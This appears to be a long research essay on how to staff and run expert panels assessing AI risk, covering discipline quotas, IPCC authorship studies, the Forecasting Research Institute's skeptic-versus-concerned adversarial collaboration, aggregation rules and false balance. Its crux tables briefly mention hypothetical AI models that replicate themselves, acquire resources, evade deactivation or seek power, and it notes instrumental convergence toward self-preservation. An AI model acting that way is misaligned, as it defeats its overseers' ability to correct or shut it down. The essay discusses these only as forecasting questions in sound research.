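Dividing seats by the *number of risks each field studies* gives a very different panel. Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 risks in seven groups, including six risks under AI system safety and failures, six under socioeconomic and environmental harm, and two under privacy and security. If computer science is assigned the safety and privacy groups, it has eight of the 24 risks and a quota of about 13 seats, less than half of what it gets by headcount. It is hard to decide which field a risk belongs to, since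 political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists could all claim false information, for example. Counting risks also gives each one the same weight, even though the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, without new mitigations, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

*Equal shares* avoid the counting but, as the splitting example shows, make the division of seats depend entirely on the list of fields. Of the four methods, counting risks looks like the best starting point for a panel that wants coverage, because it is based on what the report has to discuss. In Saeri and colleagues' study, between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. A headcount would give the fewest seats to the least-studied subjects, where a panel may most need to seek out experts.

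### What a missing field leaves out

The case for dividing seats by discipline is that fields study different steps between an AI system and the harm it causes. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and what the US economy would look like in each case. The two groups expected similar AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, puts the average chance of at least moderate progress at 61% among economists and 62% among AI experts.

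Economists and AI experts disagreed more about how AI would affect growth. Assuming the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the lower rate and 13 years at the higher one. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason powerful AI might add only modestly to growth. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. AI may be different, but a panel without economists could easily fail to discuss these precedents.

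Some of the relevant knowledge lies outside all five fields in the example. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel most often expected a major AI harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Computer science covers cyberattacks, but a panel drawn from these five fields might include nobody who knows how a power grid fails.

Researchers in different fields also differ in how much evidence they need before they draw a conclusion. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that economists have a rigorous tradition of waiting for data, and that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, by which time the systems have changed. He worried that this caution no longer suits the speed of AI. An economist might answer that extrapolating from a trend line can produce badly wrong forecasts. If a panel includes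 both people who wait for data and people who extrapolate, they have to argue about the standard of proof, which either group alone may adopt without noticing.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of knowledge is relevant to the dispute over extinction. In the podcast debates that *Why They Disagree* covers, about 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned causal models (beliefs about how one thing leads to another), 26% concerned forecasts and 11% concerned values. If that holds beyond one podcast's guests, a panel trying to settle the dispute would gain more from people who study how technologies and institutions behave than from extra ethicists. Ethicists would still be useful on other questions, such as how to compare a million deaths with the collapse of a democracy, which anyone ranking AI risks has to answer.

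### What imbalance did at the climate panel

Researchers have studied the mix of disciplines in the IPCC more closely than in any other assessment panel. In *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, Bjurström and Polk (2011) analysed the literature cited in the IPCC's third assessment. They and others have complained that the panel leans toward the natural sciences and, within the social sciences, toward economics.

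Callaghan and his colleagues objected that the earlier citation analysis had no baseline. If a tenth of climate research is social science, a report with a tenth of its citations to social science is not obviously biased. They divided each discipline's share of IPCC citations by its share of the climate literature, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. The social sciences were under-represented in the third assessment, but by the fifth, published in 2013 and 2014, they were the most over-represented discipline, at 1.32, and political science was better represented than economics. The under-represented disciplines were engineering and agriculture. Work on biochar, for example, was 3.61 times more prevalent in the literature than in the IPCC's citations.

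Whether the IPCC had enough social science therefore depends on the basis for comparison, as the division of seats did in the example. The fifth assessment gave social science more than its share of the literature, but it might still have had too little to tell governments what they need to know about changing how people live, because too little existed. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that any shortage comes from insufficient funding or production of social research on climate, and write that a perfectly proportional representation of the literature "is of course not optimal". Dividing seats differently can't supply research that nobody has done. An AI panel would face the same limit, because it could appoint a sociologist, but there would be no decade of sociological studies to draw on for systems released last year.

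Citations are only indirect evidence about authors. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* instead uses the CVs of those who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. Corbera's blog post about the study, *Who writes international climate change reports?*, describes a hierarchy in which engineering and economics dominate work on mitigation. Of the 20 authors who wrote most often with one another, 85% had worked on at least one earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more. The CVs also showed training and past jobs that the official list left out. The authors formally represented many countries, but more of them had trained in the US and UK than in any other country. Only 7% worked for an international organisation at the time, though many had done so earlier. A convener who classifies AI experts by their current job would miss the same kind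 of history.

Corbera, who had worked on the volume, said that the analysis did not challenge the validity of its messages. The aim was to learn whose perspectives were missing from its account of the problem and the possible responses. The evidence supports a claim that the report's coverage was incomplete better than it would support a claim that the report was wrong. Researchers have not given the same climate literature to two teams with different disciplines and compared the results, so we don't know which findings would have changed.

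Balanced authorship might not produce balanced summaries for governments, either. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers on mitigation over-represented research using integrated assessment models by 200%, compared with the full reports. These models simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. Whoever drafts the summary can therefore bring back an imbalance that the seat allocation removed.

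### How far apart are the fields?

If disciplines held very different views of AI risk, dividing seats among them would also give a panel a wider range of opinion. There is less evidence on whether they do than there is on doctors, because surveys of AI experts tend to report catastrophe estimates for all experts together or by type of employer.

Karger and colleagues come closest to comparing fields, and they found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 38.6% chance and AI experts gave it about 38%, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 16.5% to 60%. For growth in the late 2040s, with no scenario specified, the median forecast was 2.5% among economists and 3.0% among AI experts. The exception is the 1.8-point gap in the rapid scenario, which concerns the subject economists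 know best.

People with strong views may be overrepresented in these results, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted (about 3%) completed the survey, and such people may have been more likely to spend eight hours on it. The questions were also mostly about the economy, and two fields that agree about growth could still disagree about extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues' mid-2024 survey compares researchers by workplace rather than discipline. When asked for their greatest worry, 7% of those in companies named hype and 9% named jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of those elsewhere. Answers differed more by belief about the technology. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 10% of those who didn't. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of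 the second. A convener who wanted a range of worries on a panel would learn more by asking candidates whether they think artificial general intelligence is inevitable than by asking where they work.

The largest gap is the one in Field's survey between AI safety researchers and industry staff, and a seat formula would probably count most people in both groups as computer scientists. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Perhaps skeptics would worry more if they read the AI safety literature, or perhaps people who find its premise silly don't bother to read it.

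Specialists may not always be the most alarmed about their own subject, so adding a field to a panel would not necessarily make the panel more worried about that field's risks. In Saeri and colleagues' results, experts who knew about overreliance on AI and its unsafe use gave that risk a severity rating that placed it 20th of 24. The same risk came eighth when the whole panel, specialists and others, picked their top three concerns. The questions were different, so this is only a hint.

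### Is discipline a stand-in for opinion?

The main objection to disciplinary balance is that a person's field doesn't reliably predict their opinion, and for catastrophic risk that seems right. Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and the three co-wrote a review of the subject in 2015. Few researchers have closer expertise than Bengio and LeCun, yet Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

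LeCun is not the only exception among computer scientists. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects objections from several others. Michael Littman compared designing specific protections against advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Rodney Brooks argued that people were confusing real progress on one aspect of AI with the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. Andrew Ng preferred to work on immediate, clearly defined problems. The survey is a poor guide to what any of them thinks now, because Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think these people are mistaken and sort them by type of error, and some of the quotations are a decade old. It does show that experts in the field have long disagreed.

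Because computer scientists disagree this much and hold 28 of the 40 seats in the example, which of them are chosen can matter far more than how many. Suppose the other 12 members all put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the 28 computer scientists agree with LeCun, the panel's mean is 1.5%. If they agree with Bengio, it is 15.5%. Both panels meet the disciplinary quotas. Suppose instead that computer scientists average 10% and everyone else averages 5%. Changing from proportional seats to equal shares, which removes 20 of the 28 computer scientists, lowers the mean only from 8.5% to 6%.

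Economists also disagree with one another, and the reasons are disputed. At the July briefing, Bengio said that when economists reach different conclusions, it is typically because they expect AI to develop differently in the coming years. If he is right, an economist's forecast depends largely on a guess about technology, and a convener who appoints an economist brings that guess onto the panel along with expertise in economics.

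Karger and colleagues tested this idea and found the opposite. They had forecasts for each scenario and the probability each person gave it, so they could separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This is better evidence than Bengio's impression, though the sample was small and largely self-selected. It also strengthens the case for seating economists, since they disagree about a question economics is supposed to answer, but it means that one economist can't represent the profession.

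The objection therefore rules out disciplinary balance as a way to balance opinion, but it is much weaker against using disciplinary balance to cover the expertise a panel needs. Bengio and LeCun disagree about catastrophe, but neither is a labour economist, so a panel with both of them would still need one.

### One philosopher among thirty engineers

A panel with thirty engineers and one philosopher can list philosophy among its disciplines. Critics call this *tokenism*, meaning that the panel appears to include a field but gives it little influence. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, mentioned "a philosopher and yes, a journalist" when she introduced its members in July.

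Giving a discipline only one seat causes several problems. If a panel has one philosopher, for example, nobody else can check the philosopher's claims, so colleagues have to take them on trust or ignore them. The panel may also mistake one school of philosophy for the whole subject. And if four working groups meet at once, three of them have no philosopher.

How many members a discipline needs depends on what they are there to do. One lawyer may be enough to point out that a proposed finding misstates the law, because the other members can look up the law themselves. One economist is much less useful for estimating how many jobs AI will eliminate, because economists' estimates differ widely. If the panel picked economists at random, the average of four estimates would have half the typical sampling error of a single estimate.

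The usual response to tokenism is to guarantee each field a minimum number of members in every working group. Suppose the 40 members divide into four groups, with each person serving on one. To guarantee every field at least one member per group, the convener has to raise law, the humanities and economics to four seats each, which reduces computer science from 28 seats to 23. Guaranteeing two per group takes eight seats per field and uses up all 40, so the original proportional shares become equal ones and computer science has 8 seats instead of 28.

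A less demanding version sets minimums only for groups that clearly need a particular field. For example, both economists and two of the social scientists could join a group on AI's effects on work without taking any seats from computer scientists. Nobody seems to have established how many members from a field are enough, but two can at least check each other's claims. But a group on capabilities and loss of control could then consist entirely of computer scientists, and its conclusions would depend on which ones the convener had picked.

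## What happens when skeptics and concerned experts are seated on purpose?

A person's field is a poor guide to what they think about AI catastrophe, so a convener who wants opposing opinions on a panel has to choose members for their opinions. The most developed method for getting those members to work together usefully is *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree carry out a joint study and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 11 skeptics, who thought an AI catastrophe this century very unlikely, and 11 concerned experts. After eight weeks, each side could state the other's case, but their median estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 150.

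### How adversarial collaboration works

Scientists who disagree usually criticise each other in separate papers, where each side chooses its own tests and can keep using a disputed term in its own sense. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) recount in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 2003 that collaboration between rivals would bring science closer to the ideal of a cumulative social product. In such a collaboration, the rivals have to agree on measures and methods before anyone sees a result.

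An adversarial collaboration can involve more than two camps. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested three rival hypotheses about who is slowest to update their beliefs on evidence: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or no group in particular. They registered their plans beforehand and ran two studies with 6,181 people in total.

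On AI risk, the method has five steps. The convener identifies the skeptics and the concerned experts, usually by asking candidates for an estimate or looking up one they have already given. Everyone then gives a starting estimate for the same precisely defined event. Each side restates the other's case until the other side would recognise it. Together they look for cruxes and say how each possible answer would change their estimates. Finally, everyone estimates again, and the convener asks those who changed their estimates why.

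Restating the other side's case also works outside research. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes an event where two commentators first debated AI regulation in the ordinary way. They then had to make the strongest case for each other's views, attack their own and look for a synthesis.

Finding cruxes is the step least suited to AI risk. Psychologists who agree on an experiment can run it, but no experiment can test whether AI will destroy civilisation by 2100. The camps have to look for events that might happen within a few years and that both would accept as informative. Consciousness researchers have had a similar difficulty. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises that test a peripheral prediction instead of the theories' main claims.

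Even rivals who can run experiments seldom convert one another. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they had changed their views, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

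### The Persuasion Tournament

The Institute had already brought forecasters and experts together on a larger scale. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, therefore rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and deliberation.

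The Forecasting Research Institute recruited participants for their expertise or forecasting record, not their opinions (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The experts and superforecasters disagreed anyway. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

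Critics blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although according to the Institute's report on the tournament, the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

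The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

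Over all 38 questions, the worried experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The correlations between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the scores gave governments almost no basis for deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

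### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned experts

The Institute designed its 2023 study partly to answer the tournament's critics, with fewer people, more hours and only one main question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues first reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

The question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is so strict that an AI disaster that killed seven billion people would not count if the survivors recovered.

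The work ran through April and May 2023. Skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, then of the foundation Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, members of opposite camps met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the argument took place on an online forum. The Institute paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

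| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned camp's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but argument explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks before the study began, so all three were reacting to the news. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

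Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate either. In a closing survey, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written for itself. Skeptics knew that their opponents worried about the difficulty of controlling advanced systems and about companies' incentives to cut corners. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theory without real-world examples. This is moderately good evidence against the critics' explanation. However, a person can list arguments without grasping why others find them convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

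The study gave skeptics more preparation in the concerned experts' arguments than it gave concerned experts in the skeptics' arguments. It is therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether skeptics' arguments could reassure concerned experts. The case for concern mostly failed to persuade the skeptics.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

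Staff and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen, in nearly all cases by 2030, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it did.

The crux that would bring the camps closest together was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR tests whether AI models could pose catastrophic risks. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the crux's effect for all 121 pairings of one skeptic with one concerned participant. Blake, an alias for a skeptic, and Yael, an alias for a concerned participant, had the middle result.

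Blake puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers find the capabilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would *widen* to 30.3 points. If 2030 ends without such a finding, Yael would come down to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the odds that the two of them give, the chance of a positive finding is about 22%. The expected gap is then

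0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or roughly one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the reduction is about 5%. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and concerned participants relax a little.

Several popular topics of public debate made no difference to how the median member of either camp estimated the risk of catastrophe. These were whether US economic growth averaged 4% or more up to 2030, whether the government required testing of AI systems before deployment, and whether AI split Democrats from Republicans. On this evidence, debating those topics wouldn't bring a panel's members closer together on catastrophe.

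Members of each camp would change their views most if people like themselves changed theirs. If three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would stay the same. Skeptics would respond most to superforecasters becoming more worried. Participants were probably treating a change in their peers' opinions as a sign of strong new evidence, which is reasonable. But it means members of a mixed panel start with little reason to defer to half of their colleagues.

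The camps disagree partly because they set up the problem differently. Skeptics tended to ask how many things must go wrong for humanity to perish, while concerned participants tended to ask how many must go right for it to survive. Invented numbers show the effect. If catastrophe needs four separate failures and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival needs three separate successes and each has a 93% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.93³, or 19.6%. These results are close to the two camps' medians, though no individual step looks extreme. The dispute is therefore partly about which list of steps describes the world, and no single event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

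### A thousand years instead of one century

At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a broader set of severe outcomes over a much longer period, the next thousand years. The set now included AI halving the human population or pushing average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median skeptic put the chance of at least one of the outcomes at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stressed that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

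Two changes produced this result, the broader list and the longer period. With the broader list but the original deadline of 2100, the medians were 7.6% for skeptics and 35% for concerned participants. The ratio between the camps dropped from about 170 to under 5, because skeptics consider it much more likely that AI will do terrible damage than that it will kill everybody or end civilisation for a million years. But the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut it to 10, because concerned participants put most of the danger before 2100, while skeptics spread it over the centuries.

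Both camps also thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Skeptics put the chance at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

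For a government, this is more useful than the headline gap. A panel asked only about extinction by 2100 would have reported near-total disagreement. The same 22 people, asked about severe harm over a longer period, would have reported that both camps considered the danger serious. How much a panel appears to disagree can therefore depend as much on its mandate as on its membership. Similarly, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on it possibly misleading.

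### Were these the right camps?

The recruitment makes the gap harder to interpret. The Institute chose its skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, picking people who argued well and seemed collaborative. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters. For the concerned camp, it wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the wider effective altruism community, where AI risk is a prominent cause.

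The camps therefore differed in profession and social network as well as in opinion. Superforecasters may distrust long theoretical arguments on any subject, and people who move in the same circles may share the same assumptions. In the tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and pandemics, but the difference was much larger for AI. So a general difference between the professions probably explains only part of the gap on AI.

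A clearer design would have four groups: concerned superforecasters, skeptical superforecasters, concerned AI specialists and skeptical AI specialists. With six people in each, the Institute could have seen whether the two kinds of skeptic responded to the same cruxes. Concerned superforecasters may be scarce, but skeptical AI researchers are not. (Whether a forecasting record should earn anyone a seat is a separate matter.)

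The entry thresholds also excluded people with moderate views. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, so a typical respondent would have fallen between the two camps. That may be sensible in a study of why people at the extremes disagree, but on an assessment panel it would exclude much of the profession, and readers could mistake the two camps for all of expert opinion.

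Neither camp represented the view that present harms matter most. Someone who held that view might have qualified as a skeptic based on their probability estimates, but would then have spent 80 hours on questions about replication, lethal technology and extinction. They would have had much more to answer in Saeri and colleagues' study. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if existing practices continued. A panel setting a government's priorities would need a third camp, and adversarial collaboration can accommodate one, as Bowes and colleagues' three hypotheses show.

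Many of the study's skeptics called themselves concerned about AI. One said that even a 1% risk was high, and another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. A panel of eleven such skeptics and eleven concerned experts would be evenly split on the probability of catastrophe but might agree almost unanimously on what to do. A convener who wanted the panel to include people who think catastrophe shouldn't lead the agenda would have to ask candidates about that directly.

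### One seat, three answers

Suppose a government wants a single figure from a panel of 11, and every member holds one of the study's two final medians, 0.12% or 20%. That figure depends on how many members come from each camp and on the rule for combining their estimates.

With 11 members, the median is the sixth-highest estimate. To average the *log-odds*, the convener converts each probability p into the odds p/(1 − p), takes the logarithms, averages them and converts the average back into a probability. This gives much more weight to differences between small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly chose logarithmic measures for the cruxes because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

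| Concerned members | Skeptics | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3.7% | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 9.2% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 5 | 11.0% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 2 | 16.4% | 20% | 8.7% |

Replacing one skeptic with one concerned expert always adds 1.8 percentage points to the mean. Under the log-odds rule, it multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The median usually doesn't change, but it jumps from 0.12% to 20% when the concerned camp grows from five members to six, because the median depends on which camp has the majority.

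The method used to combine estimates can change a panel's reported figure more than reassigning several seats. Six concerned experts and five skeptics would report 2.2% if they averaged log-odds, while two concerned experts and nine skeptics would report 3.7% if they took the mean of their probabilities. A convener who wanted a low figure could therefore give concerned experts a majority and still get one by averaging log-odds.

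Real opinions are more spread out than this, which makes the median more stable. By the end of the study, the highest estimate among skeptics was 2% and the lowest among concerned participants was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%. The mean was about 12%. Removing any one person would have moved the median only to 2% or 2.4%. A few members with middling estimates can therefore keep the median from depending heavily on who fills the last seat.

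The other two rules are sensitive to extreme members, the mean to very high estimates and the log-odds average to very low ones. On the panel of six concerned experts and five skeptics, lowering one skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.0001%, the lowest final estimate in the study, halves the log-odds result from 2.2% to 1.1% and leaves the mean at 11.0%. Raising one concerned expert's estimate from 20% to 55%, the highest final estimate, instead raises the mean to 14.1% and the log-odds result only to 2.5%. The convener's choice of rule therefore determines whether the selection of skeptics or of concerned experts needs more care.

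In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports combining forecasts in general. But this result comes from short-run questions whose answers are now known, so it can't show which aggregation rule is best for forecasting catastrophe by 2100. Organizers therefore have to choose seat shares and the aggregation rule together, in public, before anyone knows the members' estimates. When two camps are this far apart, it is also worth publishing each camp's figures separately, as the Institute did, because hardly anybody on the panel may believe the combined number.

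### What a panel can deliver when nobody converges

An adversarial collaboration that ends in disagreement can still show a government what the two sides disagree about, which an ordinary report that compromised on "some experts see significant risk" would not. The 2023 study traced the dispute to different views on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. It also ruled out some explanations, such as disagreement over whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

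Asking panelists for more than a probability would give a clearer picture of their views. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose two skeptics both say 1%, but one thinks there is strong evidence that AI will remain controllable and the other thinks there is hardly any evidence either way. The same new finding could alarm the second but not the first.

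A government also gets dated tests, with each camp's predictions on record. The table gives median answers from the study.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Same, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
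| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

These tests provide stronger evidence when the event happens than when it doesn't. Based on the chances each camp gave to the testers' finding, someone who initially trusted the two camps equally should trust the concerned camp 25 times as much as the skeptics on this subject if the finding came. If it didn't, the ratio would be only 99 to 75 in the skeptics' favour. A few uneventful years would therefore be weak evidence for the skeptics, though a run of such results on unrelated questions would together be stronger evidence.

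The answers are fragile, however. After ten minutes on the last event in the table, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for catastrophe if it happened. After an hour on a version of the same question, their median was 17%, which was below their starting estimate even though the event involves AI killing large numbers of people. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Because there were only 22 people and the questions were so unfamiliar, another study could easily rank most of the cruxes differently.

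Ambiguous wording can also spoil a test. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that one version of the criteria for the testers' finding was much harder than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If the panel leaves the criteria ambiguous, both camps could claim to have won.

Most of the questions close at the end of 2030, when the Institute will be able to say which camp forecast the intervening years better. That comparison may not be very informative, because in the tournament, accuracy over about three years had almost no relation to views about 2100. Accuracy over seven or eight years may be more informative, but nobody has yet been able to check.

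Running such a panel takes a lot of moderators' time. In *AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience*, researchers had language models organise the information, structure the debate and propose experiments for a dispute in psychology. A panel on AI risk could do the same, though some members might reasonably object to an AI system drafting questions about how dangerous AI is.

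## When does balancing viewpoints become false balance?

Giving opposing camps equal seats is a good way to find out why experts disagree, but on an official panel it can also give readers the impression that experts are evenly divided, whether or not they are. *False balance* means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper, describes it as wrongly treating opposing sides as though they had "comparable epistemic standing". Media critics made the charge famous in arguments over climate reporting, where it is fairly easy to check because scientists largely agree. In the debate over AI risk, each camp accuses the other of false balance.

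### The charge against climate reporting

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). They randomly sampled 636 of 3,543 news stories on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of those, they coded the 340 that dealt with whether people contribute to the warming.

In 53% of those stories, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff judged closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% stressed doubts about it. The excess of balanced stories relative to the IPCC's reports was statistically significant in every year from 1990 on, but not in 1988 or 1989.

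Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how reporters covered what to do about warming, and treated immediate, mandatory action as the scientific consensus. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected to this second measure, because what the science shows and what people ought to do are separate questions. This good objection also applies to AI panels. Giving equal seats to people who want to halt AI development and people who don't could be fair, even if giving equal seats to both sides of a factual question would not be.

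Newspaper coverage has since become more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* repeated the analysis on 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. Nine in ten stories reported the human contribution to climate change accurately, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*. The 2004 figures are still good evidence that false balance can persist for years, but they shouldn't be used to describe climate reporting today.

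### What an even pairing does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads readers, which counting stories can't show. The study used real answers from a panel of economists. Each of 393 participants read one of four statements and saw what percentage of the economists agreed with it. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

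| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

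On the first two statements, participants who read the paired comments thought the economists agreed less, even though they could see the exact percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the last two statements, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

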